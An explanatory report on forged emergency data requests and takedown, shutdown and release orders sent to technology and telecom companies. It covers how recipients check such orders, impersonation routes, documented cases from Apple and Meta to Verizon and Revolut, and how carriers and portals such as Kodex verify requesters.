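# Forged emergency orders to technology and telecom companies

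## Emergency orders and how a recipient can check them

An emergency order is an urgent instruction from the police or another public authority to a company that holds people's data or runs a network they depend on. Phone companies, social media platforms and internet providers keep fast channels for such orders because a person in danger may not be able to wait for a court warrant. Suppose a night clerk at a phone company receives an email from someone who signs as a police officer, describes a threat to someone's life and asks for a customer's records within the hour. The clerk has to decide quickly, but the email alone does little to establish whether the officer sent it or has the power to demand the records. It also does little to establish whether the text is as the officer wrote it, whether the order still applies and whether anyone is really in danger.

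Criminals forge such messages, but the evidence is stronger for some kinds of forgery than for others. Journalists and the FBI have documented forged requests for user data, and some of the companies that answered them have confirmed it. Forged demands to remove web content are also documented. US senators said in 2021 that forged court orders, usually made by pasting in judges' signatures, had taken legitimate reviews and websites offline, according to Krebs on Security (2022), a news site about computer crime. Most of what anyone can say about forged orders to shut down a mobile network, a data centre or an AI system is inferred from genuine shutdowns and other kinds of forgery. Even for data requests, the true number is uncertain because a company that is fooled believes it helped the police. The known cases are the ones that a victim, a boastful criminal or a later investigation exposed.

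### The four kinds of order

Emergency orders differ in what they make the recipient do, and in how much a company can put right after obeying a false one.

| Kind of order | What it is | After a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency data request | A police request for user data, without a court order, on the ground that someone is in imminent danger | The company can warn the customer but cannot get the data back |
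| Takedown order | An instruction to remove content or to disable a website, account, domain or server | The company can usually put the content back; the owner has lost the time offline |
| Shutdown order | An instruction to stop a network, data centre, service or AI system | Staff can restart the service; whatever people needed it for in the meantime has failed |
| Release order | An instruction to end an emergency measure, for example to restore service or lift a quarantine | The company can reimpose the measure; whatever the measure held back may already be out |

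Emergency data requests require the least paperwork of any emergency order, and a company cannot take back data it has disclosed. Police ordinarily need a warrant or a subpoena to get subscriber records. The FBI's notice to companies, *Easy Access to Information for Conducting Fraudulent Emergency Data Requests* (2024), defines an emergency data request as one that seeks the information immediately and bypasses further review of its legitimacy.

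Shutdown orders are harder to reverse in practice than in theory, and even a genuine one can cause harm. In 2005, authorities cut mobile service in four New York road tunnels without telling the carriers. *Termination of Cellular Networks During Emergency Situations*, a summary by NSTAC, the committee that advises the US president on telecommunications, describes the disorder that followed.

The danger of a release order depends on what the measure was holding back, so an order that looks harmless because it returns things to normal can still do damage. If an operator reconnects a machine that carries self-spreading malicious software, the software can reach other machines within minutes, and isolating the original machine again does not remove it from them.

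### Four questions a check may answer

Authentication means establishing that a message comes from the person or body it names. The *Glossary* of NIST, the US standards agency, defines the term for online systems as proof that a claimant controls an authenticator, such as a password or a cryptographic key, that belongs to a particular account. A thief who has an officer's password can give that proof as easily as the officer can, so a recipient who relies on it is assuming that the officer was the one using the account.

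**Authorisation** means checking that the sender has the power to give the order. A real police officer may lack that power because the customer falls under another jurisdiction or because only a different official may order a network shut down. A company that receives a warrant can rely on the judge who issued it for this check, but no judge approves an emergency data request. Mark Rasch, a former US federal prosecutor, told Krebs on Security that there is no validated list of the people who may make such requests, and that any list would keep changing. The United States alone has roughly 18,000 police jurisdictions.

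A recipient can still check whether an order is plausible. The FBI advises companies to compare the laws cited in a request with those its supposed sender normally uses. A foreign police force, for example, has no reason to attach a US subpoena. Checking is easier when few people may give the order. Under the US procedure for mobile shutdowns, as NSTAC describes it, only a small set of homeland security officials may make the decision.

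An order from the right official may still have been altered or be months out of date. A digital signature lets the recipient detect alteration. The sender's software computes the signature from the text with a secret key, and anyone who has the matching public key can test it. If someone changes a single figure in the text, the test fails. A picture of a judge's signature gives no such protection, because a forger can paste it into any document.

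The senators' 2021 bill would require federal, state and tribal courts to digitally sign orders for surveillance, domain seizures and the removal of online content. Route Fifty's *Compromised Email Behind Fake Emergency Data Requests* (2022) presented the bill as a measure against counterfeit emergency data requests. But those requests come without a court order, so a signing rule for courts would not cover them.

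A valid signature also doesn't show that an order still applies. NIST notes that digital signatures do not protect against replay, in which an attacker captures a genuine message and sends it again. For example, a signed order to restore service after last spring's outage would still pass the signature check if an impostor sent it during a new emergency. The recipient could detect the reuse only by checking a date, an expiry time or a serial number inside the signed text. Old documents do circulate, and the FBI reported a criminal who offered real stolen subpoenas for sale.

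The clerk has the least to go on when checking whether the emergency is real, since the facts lie outside the company. An officer can invent an emergency or pass on a hoaxer's phone threat in good faith. Kodex, which runs a portal for police requests, treats whether the emergency is real as a separate question from who sent the request. Krebs on Security reported that when an official with no history in Kodex's system sends an emergency data request, Kodex warns the company receiving it that the government email address has been verified but that Kodex is still trying to verify the emergency.

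### A genuine account with a false order

A forged request can come from a real government email address. In September 2026 the British financial technology company Revolut confirmed that it had given customer data to fraudsters who sent emergency data requests from a real government agency's email domain. Martin (2026), in *Revolut handed customer data to fraudsters using government email account*, reported that the fraudsters appeared to have picked wealthy customers, many of them in the cryptocurrency business. According to notices that customers shared, the data included passport and driving licence copies, verification selfies, bank statements and transaction histories. Revolut blocked the address and alerted the agency once it discovered the fraud, but passport scans and selfies remain useful to thieves for years.

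The domain was genuine, so the request would have passed a domain check. The agency may well have had the power to ask for such records, but the impostor did not. Hackers had deceived Apple, Meta and Discord in much the same way in 2021 and 2022.

A callback, which means contacting the supposed sender through details obtained independently of the order, might have caught the Revolut fraud. *Protect against phishing*, from Guernsey's data protection authority (ODPA), advises ringing a published number and ignoring any contact details in the message. Using independent details matters most when an impostor controls the sender's account, because a reply to the sender's address may then reach the impostor. The FBI tells companies with doubts to contact both the sender and the originating authority, and contacting the authority is the more reliable check in such cases.

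A callback works only if someone at the agency can confirm the request, and a small police department may have nobody on duty at three in the morning who can. One alternative is an authenticating body, a third party that checks an order and vouches for it to the companies that must act on it. Nicholas Weaver, a security specialist at the University of California, Berkeley, told Krebs on Security that only the FBI could do this for all US state and local police, but he doubted that even the FBI could tell in real time whether a request really came from a small department. The FBI's own systems have also failed, as in November 2021, when hackers exploited a coding error in one of its web portals to send a false alert from a real fbi.gov address to thousands of state and local police bodies.

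### Three routes of impersonation

Forgers usually use a compromised account, a lookalike address or a faked caller number. Each method leaves a different part of the message genuine, so a check that stops one may not stop another.

A compromised account is a genuine official account that an impostor controls, often through a stolen or guessed password. Everything the recipient can see in the message is then authentic, even though an impostor wrote it. In *More businesses hit by email account compromises*, the incident response lead at NCSC New Zealand, the country's cyber security agency, said that phishing emails sent from a business's real address are hard to spot because they look legitimate. An impostor needs only one account at any of the tens of thousands of police bodies around the world, and Rasch observed that the arrangement is only as secure as the least secure officer's email.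 Better passwords and a second login step help, but police forces have to adopt them, and the company that receives the order has no say in that.

An impostor using a lookalike address sends the message from a domain they own, which resembles the official one closely enough to fool a hurried reader, and never enters an official system. This is the easiest of the three to block automatically, because software can compare the domain character by character with the company's list of official domains. The list has to be accurate, however, and a company that serves many countries has to know the official domains of police forces it has never dealt with. An impostor can also put a genuine official address in the sender line of an email sent from elsewhere. Mail systems can often detect this by checking whether the official domain approved the server that sent the email.

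A caller can fake the number on a phone's screen because that number is information sent with the call. US phone companies now sign this information digitally. The company that puts a call on the network attaches a grade: A if it knows the customer and has confirmed the customer's link to the number, B if it knows only the customer, and C if it knows only that the call entered through its gateway. According to the FCC's *Improving Verification and Presentation of Caller Identification Information* (2025), a draft proposal by the US telecommunications regulator, large providers use the system on 86% of the traffic they exchange. Many other calls arrive without a grade because the system works only on internet protocol networks, and parts of the US network are older.

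Even a top grade verifies only the number, so the recipient often still doesn't know who is calling. The FCC has proposed that phone companies pass on a verified name or other identity information with every top-grade call, in a text published that December (Federal Register, 2025). A name would help the clerk authenticate the caller, but it wouldn't show that the caller is authorised to make the request. The simple remedy is again to call the agency back. Faking an agency's number on an outgoing call does not divert calls made to that number, so the clerk will reach the agency itself.

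Impostors combine these methods with real names and job titles. The FBI's *Scammers Impersonating Law Enforcement and Government Officials in Fraud Schemes* (2026) counted nearly 61,000 complaints about such impersonation between January 2025 and July 2026, with losses above $1.6 billion. The complaints concern scams on members of the public, so they show that impersonating officials is common but don't measure how often impostors contact a company's night desk.

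### False acceptance and false rejection

A recipient can err by acting on a forged order (false acceptance) or by refusing or delaying a genuine one (false rejection). With a given set of checks, a company that demands more proof will accept fewer forgeries but turn away more real officers. Better checks can reduce both errors.

Urgency makes a clerk more likely to accept a forged request, most obviously because refusing a genuine one may lead to a death within hours, and everyone will know who refused, whereas answering a forged one exposes a stranger's data, perhaps without anyone noticing. Few people would want clerks to err towards refusal instead. Route Fifty reported that Senator Ron Wyden, a sponsor of the 2021 bill, told Krebs that nobody wants technology companies to refuse legitimate requests when someone's safety is at stake. The FBI warns that criminals understand this pressure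 and use it to cut short the analysis of a request.

Haste also makes people worse at telling forgeries from genuine messages. Lyu, Gao and Zhang (2025), in *The impact of time pressure and type of fraud on susceptibility*, asked 170 people in China to judge fraudulent and legitimate messages. Half had no time limit. The other half had a limit for each message, set at about the average time that the unhurried group had taken. The researchers measured discrimination with a standard index, d′:

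d′ = z(share of frauds recognised) − z(share of genuine messages wrongly called fraud)

Here z converts each share into a position on the normal curve, and a d′ of zero means guessing. d′ was 2.49 without a time limit and 1.70 with one. The time limit lowered d′ for messages that threatened the reader with harm, but made no significant difference for messages that offered a gain. An emergency data request resembles the threatening kind, although the harm it describes falls on somebody else. A lower d′ shows that people confused genuine and fake messages more often, but not whether they tended to accept fake ones or reject genuine ones.

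Some evidence about which mistakes people make under time pressure comes from a different task. In *Effects of time pressure and time passage on face-matching accuracy*, Fysh and Bindemann (2017) had students compare pairs of photographs, as a passport officer does, with only 15 or 16 impostors among 200 pairs. In the second experiment, with 60 students, a target of four seconds or less per pair produced a bias towards declaring a match, while targets of six and eight seconds did not. The first experiment, with 80 students, found no clear shift of this kind, and time pressure had a modest overall effect on accuracy in both. Time on the task mattered more. Over five blocks of the first experiment, the students' success at spotting impostors fell from 74% to 53%, while they became better at recognising genuine matches. A clerk who handles mostly genuine requests through a long shift is in a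 similar position, but has minutes rather than seconds to decide and can phone someone to check.

Urgency can also make a reader suspicious. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), a study of personalised phishing emails written by a language model, recorded participants' comments on the emails' features. Of the comments that counted urgency or pressure for or against an email, 52.4% were favourable and 47.6% unfavourable. One participant wrote that any sign of pressure made them look harder for something wrong. ODPA encourages the same suspicion because, it says, organisations rarely send urgent requests. This is of little use at a night desk that handles emergency orders, because every genuine request there is urgent too. A clerk who treated pressure as a sign of fraud would turn away real officers along with impostors.

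## Forged emergency data requests, 2021 to 2025

US law allows a company to answer an emergency data request but does not require it to. Section 2702 of title 18 of the US Code, as reproduced by FindLaw, covers companies that offer communication or remote computing services to the public. They generally may not knowingly disclose the contents of customers' stored messages to anyone, or give other customer records to a government body. There are two exceptions for emergencies, one for message contents and one for records. Under both, a company may disclose the data to a governmental entity if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving "danger of death or serious physical injury" requires it to do so without delay.

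Because the section uses the word "may", a company that doubts a request can refuse it without breaking this law. The company must believe in good faith that there is an emergency, but the section prescribes no way of checking who is asking. An impostor is not a governmental entity, so on a literal reading neither emergency exception covers a disclosure to an impostor. This matters most for messages, which a company may not give to anybody without an exception. It matters much less for names, addresses and call records, which another exception lets a company give to any person outside government. Section 2702 therefore gives little help to a customer whose home address goes to an impostor, although prosecutors can use other laws against the forger.

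The section also requires the attorney general to tell two congressional committees each year how many accounts companies voluntarily disclosed to the Department of Justice in emergencies. These figures would not reveal forgeries. They exclude anything a company gave to an impostor, as well as disclosures to state and local police.

A company has to verify for itself who sent a request, and the roughly 18,000 police agencies in the United States share no common email domain. One force may use a .gov address, another its county's domain, and a third a .org or .com address, which anyone can register. Krebs on Security (2022) reported that companies typically granted a request if the documents were in order and the address appeared to belong to a real police department's domain. Even a .gov address does not prove that the sender is genuine. Matt Donahue, who founded the police request portal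 Kodex, told Krebs on Security (2024) that in nine months he had alerted CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, more than a dozen times to compromised .gov addresses it did not know about.

### Apple, Meta and Discord

A campaign of forged requests to technology companies began as early as January 2021, according to Claims Journal's *Apple and Meta Gave User Data to Hackers* (2022), a reprint of a Bloomberg report. Bloomberg's sources believed that hackers linked to a group called the Recursion Team had sent some of the requests. Krebs on Security found that the group's founder, a 14-year-old in the United Kingdom, advertised forged requests on a crime forum in April 2021 for $100 to $250 each. Nicholas Weaver, a security specialist at Berkeley, said that sending such a request requires willingness rather than skill, and that most criminal hackers held back because they thought it too risky.

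The Recursion Team also practised swatting, which means making a false report of a bomb threat or hostage-taking so that armed police rush to a victim's home. The group later broke up, and one of its founding members went on to lead Lapsus$, an extortion group that hacked Microsoft, Nvidia, Okta and Vodafone. In March 2022 the BBC reported that British authorities had detained seven people aged 16 to 21 in connection with Lapsus$.

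In mid-2021 Apple and Meta gave out basic subscriber details in response to forged emergency data requests, three people with knowledge of the matter told Bloomberg. The details included customers' home addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses (the numbers that identify internet connections). Under its published guidelines, Apple accepted legal requests by email if they came from the requesting agency's official address. Bloomberg's sources believed the hackers were writing from police email systems they had broken into in several countries, so the sender's domain would have passed that check.

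Apple's guidelines also said the company might contact the officer's supervisor to confirm that an emergency request was legitimate. A call would probably have exposed the forgery, but the guidelines did not require one.

Meta told Bloomberg that it reviewed every request for legal sufficiency, used "advanced systems" to validate requests and blocked accounts it knew to be compromised. A legal review examines the document itself, and the forgeries looked genuine, possibly because the forgers had copied real requests from the police mailboxes they controlled. Blocking an account only helps after someone has discovered that it is compromised. Some of the documents in the campaign were signed in the names of officers who did not exist, which a company could have learned by calling the agency.

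A forger deceived Discord, a chat platform, in the same way in early 2022. The forger targeted an 18-year-old in Indiana and requested the internet address history of the Discord accounts tied to the target's phone number. Discord supplied it. The company told Krebs on Security that it had checked that the request came from a genuine source and confirmed that the law enforcement account was legitimate, and had learned only later that "a malicious actor" had compromised the account.

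Discord's statement makes clear that its staff authenticated the account correctly but had no evidence about who was using it that day. A callback to the agency might have supplied that evidence. The hacker who showed Krebs the forgery claimed that Discord normally answered emergency requests in 30 minutes to an hour. If so, staff had time to call the agency but little time to wait for a reply.

Some forgers may also have targeted police databases directly. In March 2023 US prosecutors charged two men with hacking a Drug Enforcement Administration portal that draws on 16 federal law enforcement databases. Krebs on Security reported that both allegedly belonged to a larger group that specialised in fake emergency data requests.

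### Verizon and the forged warrant

A forger can succeed without a compromised account. In September 2023 Robert Glauner, a man in New Mexico, emailed Verizon a forged search warrant for the phone records of a woman in North Carolina who had stopped talking to him after they met online. He posed as a detective in the town of Cary and described her as a homicide suspect. 404 Media's *Verizon Gave Phone Data to Armed Stalker Who Posed as Cop* reported that he wrote from Proton Mail, a private email service open to anyone. This was not an emergency data request. A search warrant is a court order, so Glauner also forged a judge's signature. According to the woman's lawsuit, as ABC 17 News reported it, he called Verizon later the same day, said the suspect was about to flee and asked the company to hurry.

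Verizon gave him the records on 5 October, along with her full name and address. The company has a security team for police demands and has told customers that it carefully reviews each one to make sure it is valid. It missed several signs of forgery that an FBI agent later listed in a sworn affidavit, described in EMEA Tribune's *Alleged stalker shows up in NC with knife, rope*, a repost of a News & Observer report. The warrant was badly formatted and lacked a standard form that North Carolina law requires. The email did not come from a government address, and the Cary police had no detective of that name. The judge was real, but she told officials that the signature was not hers.

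A reviewer could have noticed the private email address and the missing form just by reading the request. Calling the Cary police would have shown whether the detective was real. At least five days passed between the email and the disclosure, so there was time to make these checks.

The woman had also told Verizon that someone was harassing her. She told staff at a Verizon shop in late September, when she changed her number on police advice after Glauner got round a block. A note on her account, visible to the team that handled warrants, would have given that team a reason to ring the police before releasing the new number.

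Glauner sent Verizon a second forged warrant for her number on 16 October. This time the Raleigh police noticed similar formatting errors, among other problems, and rejected it. They knew what a North Carolina warrant looks like, and a national phone company can also learn what warrants look like, at least in the 50 states.

After the Verizon case, the digital rights group EFF argued that companies should publish clear requirements for police requests and train every employee who handles them to recognise fraud. Such training would very likely have stopped Glauner, but it would have helped Discord less, because the request its reviewers saw came from a real police account.

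### The FBI notice and PayPal's refusal

By August 2024 the FBI had seen an increase in posts on criminal forums about fraudulent emergency data requests, and that November it sent companies the notice quoted earlier. It believed that the posts and a growing trade in stolen government logins had led more criminals to use the method. Its evidence was mostly criminals' claims about themselves. In August 2023 one offered to teach others, for $100, how to make the requests themselves. In March 2024 another boasted of controlling government email accounts from more than 25 countries. The FBI published no count of forged requests or of the companies that had answered them, so the notice is better evidence of an active market than of how often the method works.

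One seller in that market charged $1,000 to $3,000 per successful request in 2024, about ten times what the Recursion Team's founder had asked in 2021, according to Krebs on Security. Two advertisements are too few to establish a price trend. The 2024 seller also warned customers that some attempts would fail and offered refunds, which suggests that companies were refusing at least some forgeries.

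The FBI notice describes one refusal that the company confirmed. In March 2024 a criminal posted photographs of a fraudulent emergency data request sent to PayPal. PayPal told the FBI that the forger had submitted a false request under a mutual legal assistance treaty, which lets one country's authorities obtain evidence from another's. The request cited a child trafficking investigation and included a case number and a legal code for verification, but PayPal denied it.

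The FBI did not explain which check worked. The form of the request may have given it away, since treaty requests normally pass between governments and take too long to suit an emergency. The FBI observed that criminals use the names of emergency requests, subpoenas and treaty requests interchangeably, whereas police treat emergency requests as entirely separate. A reviewer who knows the difference can catch that confusion. The case number did not help authenticate the sender, because a forger can invent one. It would have been useful only in a callback to the foreign authority.

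Donahue told Krebs on Security that some of Kodex's prospective customers had a newer worry, that criminals would use false police requests to freeze or seize money in an account. A company could release an account it had frozen by mistake, but it might never recover money it had transferred.

### Charter and Revolut

In December 2025 WIRED reported that Charter Communications, a US cable and internet provider, had answered a false emergency data request within minutes. That leaves very little time to verify a request by calling the agency, particularly if its switchboard has to find the officer. WIRED also reported that a forger claimed to have made up to 500 successful requests, though people who trade in stolen data have a reason to exaggerate their success.

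The account used in the 2026 fraud against Revolut belonged to an Italian prefecture, a local office of the national government, and authorities in Reggio Calabria have opened a judicial investigation, according to *Revolut hackers demand €2.1m as Italian authorities get into action* (Kitson, 2026). *Revolut Confirms Data Breach Through Fake Government Requests* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the requests carried valid technical authentication for the domain and that Revolut's employees fulfilled them as standard legal compliance. As at Discord, the check confirmed the domain but could not identify the person using it.

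It also treated each request separately. Revolut referred to a "very limited group of customers" and declined to give a number, but Euronews' *Revolut hack* (2026) put it at 700 European clients. The hackers claimed to have spent months posing as law enforcement, according to The Irish Times' *Hackers say they breached Italian state email to target Revolut ‘crypto whales’* (2026). If either claim is near the truth, a single address asked about an improbable number of people, since one Italian prefecture is unlikely to face hundreds of life-threatening emergencies that all involve rich customers of the same company. Software that counted requests by sender could have flagged the address to a reviewer long before the hackers went public. Martin noted that nobody yet knew whether the impostors had used the same domain against other financial companies.

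### Forgeries among genuine requests

Forged requests arrive in the same queue as many genuine ones. Some companies publish how many emergency requests they receive. Claims Journal reported the figures for Apple and Meta, and Krebs on Security reported those for Verizon. The daily averages are calculated from the totals.

| Company and period | Emergency requests | Average per day | Share answered |
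|---|---|---|---|
| Apple, July to December 2020 | 1,162, from 29 countries | 6 | 93% |
| Meta, January to June 2021 | 21,700 | 120 | 77%, with at least some data |
| Verizon, July to December 2023 | More than 36,000 | About 200 | About 90% of all police demands, emergency or not |

These totals include any forgeries that the companies failed to notice, so the true number of emergencies can't be calculated from them. The known cases involve a handful of companies over five years. Even if the forger who claimed 500 successes was telling the truth and sent them all to Verizon in the second half of 2023, they would make up less than 1.4% of the emergency requests Verizon received in that period, though this figure leaves out other forgers.

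Kodex's figures look much worse, since 485 of the 1,597 emergency requests it processed in a year failed a second round of verification. But they don't measure the rate of forgery either, because a genuine officer can fail a check by not answering in time, and the companies that pay for a service like Kodex's may attract more impostors than most.

If forgeries are rare, a reviewer who relies on suspicious signs will stop many real officers for each impostor. Suppose, for illustration, that one in every 1,000 of Verizon's 36,000 emergency requests was forged, and that its reviewers caught every forgery but also doubted 5% of the genuine requests. They would delay about 1,800 genuine requests to catch 36 forged ones. Refusing every suspicious request would be a terrible policy, but phoning the agency about each one would mean about ten calls a day.

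A callback on every emergency request would be affordable too, at least for a company of Verizon's size. At ten minutes a call, 200 requests a day would take about 33 hours, or just over four eight-hour shifts. The harder problem is the delay, and what to do when the agency doesn't pick up. Allison Nixon, chief research officer at the security firm Unit 221B, told Bloomberg that the staff who handled these requests had saved lives because the law gave them the flexibility to respond quickly. She said that in every case where a company complied with a forged request, somebody there had been trying to do the right thing. Refusing every request after a failed callback would put some lives at risk, but always complying would give impostors a reason to impersonate agencies that nobody staffs at night.

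### Harm to the victims

Forgers of data requests choose most of their victims in advance, so the harm differs from that of an ordinary data breach, in which thieves take whatever the database holds. Someone familiar with the 2021 investigation told Bloomberg that hackers had used the Apple and Meta data in harassment campaigns. Bloomberg's sources thought financial fraud might be the main purpose, because a thief who knows a customer's details is more likely to pass the security checks on the customer's other accounts. A forger who obtains a home address can also use it for swatting. Nobody has published a count of the people harmed.

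The Verizon case is the best documented because it ended in court. Once Glauner had the woman's new number, he resumed his calls and messages. Over ten days in October 2023 he left her mother ten voice messages, saying he would not stop until he reached her daughter. He reported a false suicide threat at the woman's address, sent her father a photograph of her and rang her workplace so often that he disrupted the business. She eventually bought a second phone and gave him the number, hoping he would leave her family and colleagues alone. On 5 November he told her he was on his way, and he later sent a threatening text that mentioned buying a gun. She and her family left their home.

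Police arrested him the next night in a neighbour's yard. He was carrying a knife and had rope in his car. He pleaded guilty to stalking, transmitting a threat, three counts of aggravated identity theft and three of fraud in obtaining confidential phone records. He received 65 months in prison, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of North Carolina announced in April 2025 (*Albuquerque Man Sentenced for Threatening and Stalking a Raleigh Woman*).

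In 404 Media's *Verizon Gave Her Data to a Stalker*, the woman said the disclosure had permanently changed her life and worsened her existing anxiety and post-traumatic stress. Glauner had also harassed her daughter's therapist. While the police were still looking for the sender, a Verizon representative texted the woman that whoever had done this "also victimized us". Glauner was convicted of defrauding Verizon, but the company, unlike the woman, had the means to check the warrant.

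Revolut's customers face a longer-lasting and less visible risk. A security adviser at the firm Huntress told Poireault that the exposed records were "a complete identity theft kit". The hackers also demanded money from Revolut to keep the data private, $3 million according to Euronews and €2.1 million according to Kitson. Martin reported that Marc Zeller, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur, complained that Revolut had recently told him to hand over a large amount of information or lose his account, and had then passed it to hackers. His complaint supports EFF's point about the Verizon case that impostors can obtain so much from a single request because companies collect and keep so much. A company that stored fewer identity documents would expose less if it accepted a forged request, though financial companies must by law identify their customers and can't simply delete the files.

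Victims have found it hard to hold companies accountable for the mistake. The woman in North Carolina sued Verizon in August 2024 and asked for a jury trial. She alleged negligence, reckless infliction of emotional distress and breach of the Stored Communications Act, which contains section 2702. In September 2025 a federal judge sent her claims against the company to private arbitration, according to Law360's *M.D. v. Verizon Communications, Inc. et al*. He found that her claims were not covered by a federal law that lets people who allege sexual harassment avoid arbitration.

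## How carriers, clouds and platforms check police requests

Victims have little recourse once a company accepts a forged request, so their protection depends mostly on the staff who receive police requests. Large companies employ dedicated teams for this work. T-Mobile's *Transparency Report for 2025* (2026) describes one that is on duty around the clock, all year. The carrier received 577,245 legal demands in 2025, of which 107,969 were emergency requests, including requests from 911 call centres.

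### From intake to disclosure

A response team receives a request, checks who sent it, reviews its legal basis, decides whether to comply, sends any data and records what it did. Companies differ most in how they receive requests. Microsoft receives all police requests through a secure portal for agencies and officers it has vetted, according to its *Government Requests for Customer Data Report*. Meta also has a portal, which officers need a government-issued email address to enter, according to its *Information for law enforcement authorities*. Officers can write by post instead, but Meta warns that this takes longer.

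A company with a portal can do part of the identity check when an officer registers, while a company that takes requests by email has to check identity from scratch with each message. Verizon's *United States Transparency Report* (2026) and AT&T's *Transparency Report*, like T-Mobile's, do not explain how staff confirm who is asking. The carriers may have good reason to leave this out, since forgers can read the reports too.

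Reviewers then check whether the document they received is sufficient for the data the officer wants. T-Mobile accepts a subpoena for a customer's name and address, but it requires a search warrant, which a judge grants only on probable cause, for the live location of a phone. AT&T rejects demands with missing pages or signatures, and would reject a subpoena for a wiretap because a wiretap needs a judge's approval. Microsoft also looks for wrong dates and for requests that exceed the agency's authority or jurisdiction. It rejected about 22% of the 28,120 police requests for consumer data that it received in the second half of 2024. This kind of review should catch a careless forger like the one who deceived Verizon in 2023, but not one who has copied a valid document exactly.

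In an emergency, companies accept a written statement from the police in place of a court document. Verizon requires an officer to certify the emergency in writing, and T-Mobile may release a phone's location and even the content of messages if it receives a similar certification. Microsoft requires a signed request on official letterhead that describes the emergency and explains how the data would help.

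Microsoft's demand for an explanation is more useful than its demand for a letterhead, which a forger can copy. A reviewer can use the explanation to check whether the requested data fits the emergency. Police looking for a missing child can obviously use the last place a phone connected, but have much less use for a year of billing records. Microsoft also discloses only the data it believes would help the police deal with the emergency, which reduces the harm if the request is false.

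Reviewers can rarely check whether the emergency described in a request is real. If an officer emails about a kidnapping, for example, the carrier has no record of the kidnapping to consult. Nelson (2026), giving evidence to the US Senate on behalf of T-Mobile, said that carriers have no insight into the investigations behind the requests they receive. Requests from 911 centres are a partial exception, because each concerns a particular emergency call that the carrier can look for in its own records. Verizon received 5,850 of these requests in the first half of 2026.

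Verizon's figures suggest that it answers almost every emergency request from the police. In the first half of 2026 it released no records for about 6% of all demands, including about 7% of subpoenas and 14% of warrants and orders. The subpoenas, warrants and orders that produced no records total roughly 11,400, which accounts for the whole 6%. If Verizon rounded its percentages to the nearest whole number, it left fewer than 2% of its 35,001 emergency requests from police unanswered. Some of those may have been genuine requests about another carrier's customers. A low refusal rate makes sense if nearly all the requests are real, but it also gives a forger who reaches the queue a good chance of getting records.

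After approving a request, Microsoft returns the data through the same portal. An impostor who controls only an officer's mailbox would also need access to the portal to collect it. A company that replies by email would send the data straight to the mailbox the impostor controls.

Customers may also get no warning of an emergency request. Meta and Microsoft normally tell users about a request before disclosing anything, but both make an exception for emergencies. The exception is reasonable, since a warning could alert a kidnapper. Meta says it will give notice later, once it believes in good faith that the exceptional circumstances have passed and no law forbids it. Even late notice would let a victim change a phone number or warn relatives, and might prompt questions that expose the forgery.

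Logging a request matters as much for later requests as for the request itself. The carriers publish totals from their logs once or twice a year, but the Revolut case suggests that a count by sender is more useful for catching forgeries.

### What each check establishes

Companies combine several checks, and each leaves a different opening for an impostor.

| Check | What a pass establishes | Who can still get through |
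|---|---|---|
| Official email domain | The message came from the agency's mail system | An impostor with a compromised account |
| Callback | Someone at the agency confirms the request | A dishonest insider |
| Supervisor confirmation | A superior knows about the request and supports it | An impostor who supplied the "supervisor's" contact details |
| Portal account | The sender can log in to an account the company approved earlier | A thief with the login, or an impostor who registered in an officer's name |
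| Registered device | The login came from a device the company already knew | An impostor who registered their own device or controls the officer's |
| Behaviour over time | The request resembles the sender's earlier ones | A patient impostor who imitates an officer's habits |

A callback and a supervisor's confirmation both involve a second person, so an impostor with one stolen password cannot pass either check alone. A supervisor can also help establish whether an officer is authorised to make the request, which checking the email domain cannot do. For example, a genuine officer may have no legitimate reason to ask for an ex-partner's address, and a supervisor is better placed than the company to notice.

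Calling back to verify a request doesn't work if staff take the contact details from the request itself, because a forger can choose who answers. Amazon made this mistake when it called a number supplied in a forged request. The number should come from a directory the company already trusts, not from a website at the sender's email domain, because a forger who registers a lookalike domain can also put a fake police website on it.

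It is easy to make mistakes under pressure when verifying an officer's identity. Meta, for instance, requires every request to include a direct phone number for the officer. That number is useful for questions about the case, but it is safe to use for authentication only after the agency, reached through its published number, confirms that it belongs to the officer.

Account registration can also fail to confirm that an applicant is a police officer. In 2025, Amazon asked officers registering for its request portal for details to authenticate their professional credentials, and sent a code to the phone number they gave. Entering the code showed only that the applicant had the phone, so Amazon had to rely on the credential check to confirm that the applicant was an officer.

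Officers without an account could use a separate Amazon emergency form, on which they declared that they were authorised law enforcement officers and that their request met Amazon's conditions for an emergency. The declaration may make it easier to prosecute someone who lies, but it isn't evidence of who they are. Amazon's staff may have made further checks before answering.

In 2024, Google also had a way around its portal. An officer who had no portal account, or who could not reach the site, could email a signed emergency form from a government address. An impostor with a compromised government email account could therefore avoid the portal's registration check. Companies keep such routes open because an officer in a small town may need Google's help only once in a career, and applying for an account during an emergency could delay that help. But if the route for unregistered officers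 has weaker checks, a careful forger will prefer it, however strong the portal's checks are.

### Kodex and shared records of requesters

A company that sees a requester for the first time has no past behaviour to compare the request with. The portal company Kodex tries to solve this by pooling information from the companies it serves. According to Krebs on Security, its founder, the former FBI agent Matt Donahue, said in November 2024 that 60 technology companies were routing all their police requests through Kodex. One user is Twilio, whose software lets businesses make calls and send texts. Twilio's *Law Enforcement Requests Guidelines* require officers to apply through Kodex from a registered email domain.

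An official must open a Kodex account before sending a request. Kodex then gives the official a score similar to a credit rating. Someone with a long history of valid requests scores higher than someone whose first message is an emergency data request. If one company receives a fake request, Donahue said, Kodex can keep the sender from deceiving the others.

Kodex acts as an authenticating body, but it is also a vendor with an interest in portraying email as unsafe. Its guide *Fraudulent emergency data requests*, which is also marketing, argues that a check on the domain, letterhead and badge number "verifies the costume". It recommends that a company confirm that the agency exists, that the named investigator works there and that the request resembles those the agency and investigator usually make. The argument is sound despite Kodex's commercial interest, since Discord and Revolut both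 accepted forged requests sent from genuine official accounts. The claim that only a shared network can judge behaviour is more self-serving, because a single company could have noticed one prefecture asking about hundreds of its customers.

Pooling requests across companies helps most when a forger sends only a few to each. If an impostor sends one request to each of 50 companies, Kodex can see that all 50 came from the same supposed officer, which no single company could see. Pooling helps much less with a genuine officer who has never used the system, because that officer has no history, just like an impostor with a new account, and makes an equally urgent claim. Kodex says it has verified 15,000 government agencies and 150,000 investigators. Even if all those agencies were US police forces, which they are not, about 3,000 of the country's roughly 18,000 forces would be missing.

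Sharing verification results also spreads mistakes. Kodex presents this as an advantage, since a requester who fails verification at one company has failed at all of them. That helps block impostors, but a real officer whom Kodex wrongly suspends loses access to 60 companies at once. Kodex suspended nearly 4,000 law enforcement users in the year to November 2024, including 460 from US agencies and 1,521 from the Asia-Pacific region, according to Krebs on Security. The figures do not distinguish between impostors, officers whose accounts had been stolen, and users who had simply failed a check.

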